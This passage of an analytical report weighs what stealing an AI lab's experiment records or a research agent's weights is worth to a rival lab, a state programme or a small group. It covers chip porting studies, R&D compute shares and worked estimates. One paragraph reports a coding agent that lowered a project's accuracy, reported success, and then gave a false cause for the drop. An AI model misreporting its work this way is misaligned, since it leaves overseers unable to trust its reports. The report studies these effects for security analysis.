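The records show calls to the lab's internal software but don't include the software itself. The thief's agent can write a substitute, as Opus 5 did for the paper whose release lacked a test program. But a program that runs on eight chips is much easier to replace than one that keeps a large cluster busy.

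### Moving a recipe to different hardware

A thief with plenty of compute may have the wrong kind of chips. Most published training code is for NVIDIA's GPUs, while a Chinese developer, for example, may have to use Huawei's Ascend chips. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of moving training code from one to the other. They took a public entry in a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, and moved it from eight NVIDIA H100s to eight Ascend 910Cs.

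| Version of the program | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100s, with NVIDIA's compiler | 128 seconds |
| H100s, without the compiler | 338 seconds |
| Ascend chips, first working version | 563 seconds |
| Ascend chips, after 12 hours of tuning by a general coding agent | 419 seconds |
| Ascend chips, after 12 hours of tuning with TrainBridge | 283 seconds |

The Ascend chip nominally has about 76 per cent of the H100's computing speed, so the hardware alone would explain a time of about 170 seconds. Most of the remaining gap came from software. On NVIDIA's chips, a compiler merges many small operations into larger ones before the program runs. The equivalent compiler for Ascend did not produce a complete, working program.

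TrainBridge gives a coding agent the GPU program before and after compilation, so the agent can see what the compiler changed and make similar changes by hand. Over 27 versions of the contest program, the Ascend chips' running time fell from 4.0 to 2.0 times that of the GPUs. A thief in this position would therefore need about twice the machine time for the same run. She would also need access to NVIDIA chips to get the compiled program, unless it was among the stolen files. The test runs take minutes on eight chips, and large clusters add communication problems that the test doesn't cover.

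Code moved to different hardware can also run without errors but give worse results. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten research projects from NVIDIA GPUs to Google's TPU chips. Eight of the ten still met their goal afterwards. The median project cost $9.74 in agent fees and took 1.88 hours, and people stepped in 2.4 times on average. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message.

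In a separate trial on four chips, one project's accuracy fell from 86.53 to 84.89 per cent, but the agent reported success. The original program capped the size of each update after combining all 32 examples in a batch. The moved version capped it separately for each chip's eight examples and then averaged the results, which is probably why the model learned more slowly. When the researchers asked about the gap, the agent blamed the chips' number format, but a run on a single chip with the same format had matched the GPU result.

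Such errors showed up only when someone compared the new run with one on the original hardware. Few projects had any other check, since only seven of the 148 repositories that Sun and colleagues collected contained tests by their authors. Stolen logs would help because they show the error at every stage of the lab's original run, so a thief could see where her own run began to drift without owning the lab's type of chip.

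The best public account of switching chips at production scale is from Meta, which trains recommendation models on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, report that tuning made training on AMD chips up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. Across a set of production models, the AMD chips reached 101 per cent of the NVIDIA chips' speed. The team wrote that AI agents had "fundamentally lowered the cost of switching". Some of the gains came from redesigning the models to fit AMD's larger memory. The team also included engineers from AMD, which sells the chips, and few thieves could get such help. But Meta and AMD have published their improvements as open-source software, so other developers who switch can start with them.

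Agents also need more tokens and time to write code for less common chips. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), an agent wrote 110 basic operations for six types of chip. On the five types not made by NVIDIA, it used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and took 1.67 to 2.00 times as long as on the NVIDIA chip. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running trained models on Huawei chips, describes workarounds that were hard to find in the vendor's documentation and "costly to rediscover". A lab's records contain many such workarounds, but only for the chips the lab uses.

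Together, these studies suggest that unfamiliar hardware costs a well-funded thief extra money and some weeks of work. It would not stop her.

### Results tied to the setting that produced them

Some findings lose their value outside the experiment that produced them, no matter who has the files. Anthropic's attempt to reuse its agents' methods for supervising a strong model with a weaker one is a good test of this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat preferences. Both models were tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours.

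The researchers then applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and computer code, retuning the settings without changing the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code.

Next, they tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78 in the original test, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking Sonnet 4 for only a one-letter answer was a poor way to elicit its judgements, and that a richer method might have worked.

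This failure is a reason to value the records less, whether the lab or a thief holds them. Anthropic had the agents, the code, the staff and the infrastructure, and still could not make the idea work on a large model at the first attempt. A score of 0.78 in a stolen results table would look like a major discovery. The table might also contain successes that depend on a quirk of the data. On the mathematics problems, for instance, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, which has nothing to do with supervising a stronger model.

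Research done directly on the target avoids much of this problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours correcting alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best brought the early version's alignment scores close to those of the released version. According to the full paper, Anthropic (2026), that solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, and the team measured only the ten failures it was trying to fix.

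A thief could easily copy a set of 2,400 examples, but it corrects the faults of one model, and her own model may have different ones. To repeat the search on her model, she would need the machines to retrain it dozens of times and a test for each fault. The paper also found that starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not improve their results. That agrees with the tests that compared agents with and without their own history, in which strong agents gained little from records when they could score an idea quickly.

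### What recorded experiments can save

A lab's published recipe doesn't show most of what the lab spent on experiments. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at the report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The report's figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation removes one part of a design to measure how much it contributed.

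Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That figure isn't comparable to the cost of the final run, because the hardware serves many projects for years, but the gap shows how little the final run's cost can reveal about the cost of finding the recipe.

Denain and Wu (2026) made a closer comparison for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute went into the final training runs of released models. The last column below shows the rest of the companies' R&D compute.

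| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $190 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $110 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, the production of synthetic training data, and models the companies never released. In its OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI also included "derisking runs" in this category, which are trial runs that prepare for a final one. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learned what works could repeat a result for a fraction of the original cost.

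The last column is therefore an upper limit on the compute a thief could save by stealing the records. The true saving would be well below it, because she would have to regenerate the synthetic data unless she stole it too, and she would need to run her own experiments to adapt the recipe to her model.

If knowledge of what works saves a lot of compute, companies that follow the leaders should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 per cent without one family of models whose cost they had to estimate. The evidence also comes from followers who learned from publications, rumours and the leaders' models, which gave them less than a complete set of records would.

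The saving in time can be larger than the saving in money. Epoch AI notes that testing whether an algorithm still works at a larger scale takes a lot of compute, which gives companies that have it an advantage. At its rate of spending, MiniMax would have needed about 35 years to pay for OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute. A small developer that stole the results of these tests would have answers it could not have obtained on its own.

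### Stolen weights and stolen insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the two main things a thief can take, weights and insights, and argue that certain insights are in some respects more valuable strategically than any single model. Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without further research. A stolen insight can't be run, but the thief can apply it to several generations of models and adapt it to her own machines.

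Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a new model, but could have made every language model she trained afterwards much easier to use.

A thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to apply a stolen insight might sell it to someone better equipped, or use it to fill one specific gap in their own abilities. The value of a stolen insight therefore depends more on the thief than the value of stolen weights does. The RAND researchers warn that, at worst, theft could "compress years of AI progress".

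The weights of a research agent don't fit this contrast neatly, because a thief can use them immediately and they produce insights. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would do little for China. But if China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, he argued, it could start automating its own AI research immediately, even if it had been far behind. The argument is weaker for a thief who is short of compute, because the agent still needs machines to run the experiments it designs.

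### A stock of results and a rate of research

Stolen records save a thief time only once, because they contain only past results. A stolen agent keeps producing new results, so its value grows for as long as it is better than anything else the thief could use. To compare the two, a simple calculation measures both in months of research at the pace the thief could manage with the best substitute agent. Every input is an assumption chosen for illustration.

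Suppose the records cover six months of work, 80 per cent of the results are usable without the lab's agent, and the thief already knew a quarter of them from papers, rumours or her own experiments. Then the records save her

6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3.6 months

Now suppose instead that she steals the agent's weights and no records. The agent makes her research m times as fast as the best substitute would, and after six months an equally good substitute becomes available. Her gain is

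6 × (m − 1) months

| Speed compared with the best substitute (m) | Gain from the agent | Gain from the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.3 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.6 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.6 months |

The two thefts are equally valuable at m = 1.6, but nobody has published a measurement of m. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, allows a rough guess. If better agents double the pace of research every year, an agent four months ahead of the best substitute would give an m of about 1.3, and one six months ahead about 1.4. At either value, the records would be worth more than the agent. An unreleased model with a longer lead could be worth more than the records.

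The calculation favors the agent by assuming that it keeps its whole advantage for six months and then loses it all at once. If the advantage instead shrinks steadily to nothing over those six months, the gain halves, and the agent has to be 2.2 times as fast to match the records.

The calculation also treats six months of the lab's work as six months of the thief's. If the lab had the faster agent all along, its records contain 6 × m months of work at her pace and save her 3.6 × m months. With that change alone, the two thefts are equal at m = 2.5, when each is worth nine months.

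The formula also omits two effects that would make the agent worth more to a thief. Faster research can lead to a better agent, which speeds up research again. The agent would also help the thief read the records. If it raised the usable share from 80 to 95 per cent, the records would be worth 4.3 months instead of 3.6, so stealing both would be worth more than the two separate thefts combined.

### Repeated thefts, short shelf life and scarce compute

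A thief who can copy new records every month also gets a steady speedup. Under the same assumptions, each month's records save her 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 months, so she advances 1.6 months for every month that passes. This matches the benefit of an agent with m = 1.6 and has no fixed end date. It grows if the lab speeds up, because each month's records then contain more. A second theft a few days after the first would add almost nothing.

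A short shelf life reduces the value of the records quickly. Suppose that, instead of a quarter being known already, each result loses half its value every three months, as others discover it or something better replaces it. For records spread evenly over six months, an average of about 54 per cent of the value remains on the day of the theft. The saving falls from 3.6 months to

6 × 0.8 × 0.54 = 2.6 months

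If the thief then takes three months to adapt the results to her own systems, it halves again to 1.3. The stolen agent's lead is also temporary. Open-weight models have trailed the best public ones by roughly three to seven months, and if the lead lasted three months, the agent with m = 2 would be worth three months instead of six.

Scarce compute reduces the value of the agent. Suppose the thief spends half her research time waiting for experiments to finish, and a stolen agent does the other half twice as fast. The research then takes three-quarters as long, so m is about 1.33 instead of 2, and the gain over six months falls from 6 months to 2. The records lose less value, since each one is an experiment she doesn't have to run.

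Without compute, the thief can hardly use the records either. She can read that a technique works at a large scale, but she can't train anything at that scale.

### A rival lab, a state programme and a small group

The same theft is therefore worth very different amounts to different thieves. The figures below come from the same two formulas, with assumed inputs for three thieves. Each case has six months of records and a six-month lead for the agent.

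| Thief | Share usable | Share not already known | Records are worth | m | Agent is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | 90% | 50% | 2.7 months | 1.1 | 0.6 months |
| State programme | 70% | 80% | 3.4 months | 1.5 | 3.0 months |
| Small group | 5% | 90% | 0.3 months | 1.05 | 0.3 months |

A rival lab has the compute, the staff and an agent almost as good as the stolen one, so the stolen agent adds little, but the lab can use nearly everything in the records. It already knows much of what they contain, since its researchers read the same papers and try similar ideas. The most valuable records for a rival are probably those of failed large runs, which nobody publishes.

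A state programme can be almost as well equipped but may have different chips, weaker agents and fewer people with experience of training large models. In this example it gains about equally from both thefts. It may also gain the most from copying the internal software, training data and evaluation suites. If that raised the usable share of the records from 70 to 90 per cent, the records would be worth another month, but the internal software would be less useful on different chips. A state is also the thief most likely to have the patience to steal repeatedly.

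A small group can hardly use a recipe for training a large model, so the 5 per cent in the table covers techniques it could apply to a downloaded model. This may be too low, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting are cheap and could let small teams improve publicly available models considerably. The group could still sell what it can't use to a rival lab or a state programme, in which case the buyer's figures apply.

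Months of research are a poor measure of what the agent's weights are worth to a small group, which would probably want to use the model directly, for example to break into computer systems. It could start as soon as it had machines able to run the weights. A lab that worries mainly about criminals therefore has more reason to protect the weights than the records, though the reverse may be true if it worries mainly about competitors.

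### Other estimates

Three published estimates bear on the value of a lab's secrets, and converted into months they range from 2.5 to about 48.

The newest estimate is from *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by Buck on Redwood Research's blog. He asks how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a leading AI company. His median guess is 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he has asked.

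*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published that April. In the scenario, China's best models are about six months behind those inside American companies until early 2027, when China steals the weights of the leading American model. Dean defines a company's algorithmic secrets as the most useful 10 kilobytes of new information each month, about four pages of text. He estimates that stealing them means moving a million times less data than stealing the weights, but his own figures, one kilobyte for the secrets and two terabytes for the weights, imply a factor of two billion.

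In 2024 Aschenbrenner claimed in Situational Awareness that stealing American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth at least a tenfold increase in compute to China, and perhaps a hundredfold. He put the gain from better algorithms at a little over threefold a year, so a tenfold gain takes about two years and a hundredfold gain about four. He also expected gains from other improvements to models, which would shorten both periods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a similar trend of about threefold a year. At that rate, the 3.6 months in the worked example would be worth only about 1.4 times as much compute.

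| Estimate | What it measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, 2026 | The information an employee has and a well-connected outsider lacks | 2.5 |
| Worked example | Research time that six months of records would save | 3.6 |
| Dean, 2025 | China's lag in the scenario until it steals the weights | About 6 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Algorithmic secrets built up over several years | About 24 to 48 |

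Buck's figure is low partly because he is asking about information that helps make AI safe. He ranks algorithms and architectures as the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, but a rival would steal the records to get them. He already hears a good deal from friends at AI companies, so he starts out knowing more than most thieves would. He also notes that an employee doesn't learn everything the company knows, whereas someone with all the records could find out things most employees haven't heard.

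But Buck also has a general reason to doubt the secrets' value, since open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. He acknowledges that their developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so they may know less about training methods than their models' scores suggest.

Aschenbrenner's figure is high because he expected American labs, which he said had already stopped publishing their advances, to pull years ahead if they kept their secrets. By 2026, measured gaps for public models were only months. That doesn't refute his forecast, which depended on secrecy. Leaks and distillation may have kept the gap small, and labs also hold back some of their best models. Still, six months of records can't be worth two years of progress unless the lab was working several times as fast as the thief. Aschenbrenner was estimating the loss of everything a lab had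 discovered over years and not published.

The six-month gap in Dean's scenario is China's total lag, and missing secrets are only one possible cause of it. Dean expected security around secrets to stay weak enough through 2026 that even a moderately funded thief could get them. China still remains about six months behind in the scenario until it takes the weights. Dean doesn't say how much China learns before then, but his forecast fits the view that secrets alone don't close the gap.

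All three estimates also include knowledge that people hold. Buck's employee can ask a colleague what a result means. Aschenbrenner worried about rivals hiring researchers who knew the secrets, and Dean thought about a thousand employees could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. Someone who recruits one of those employees also gets some of the unwritten know-how, which a thief with only the records has to replace.
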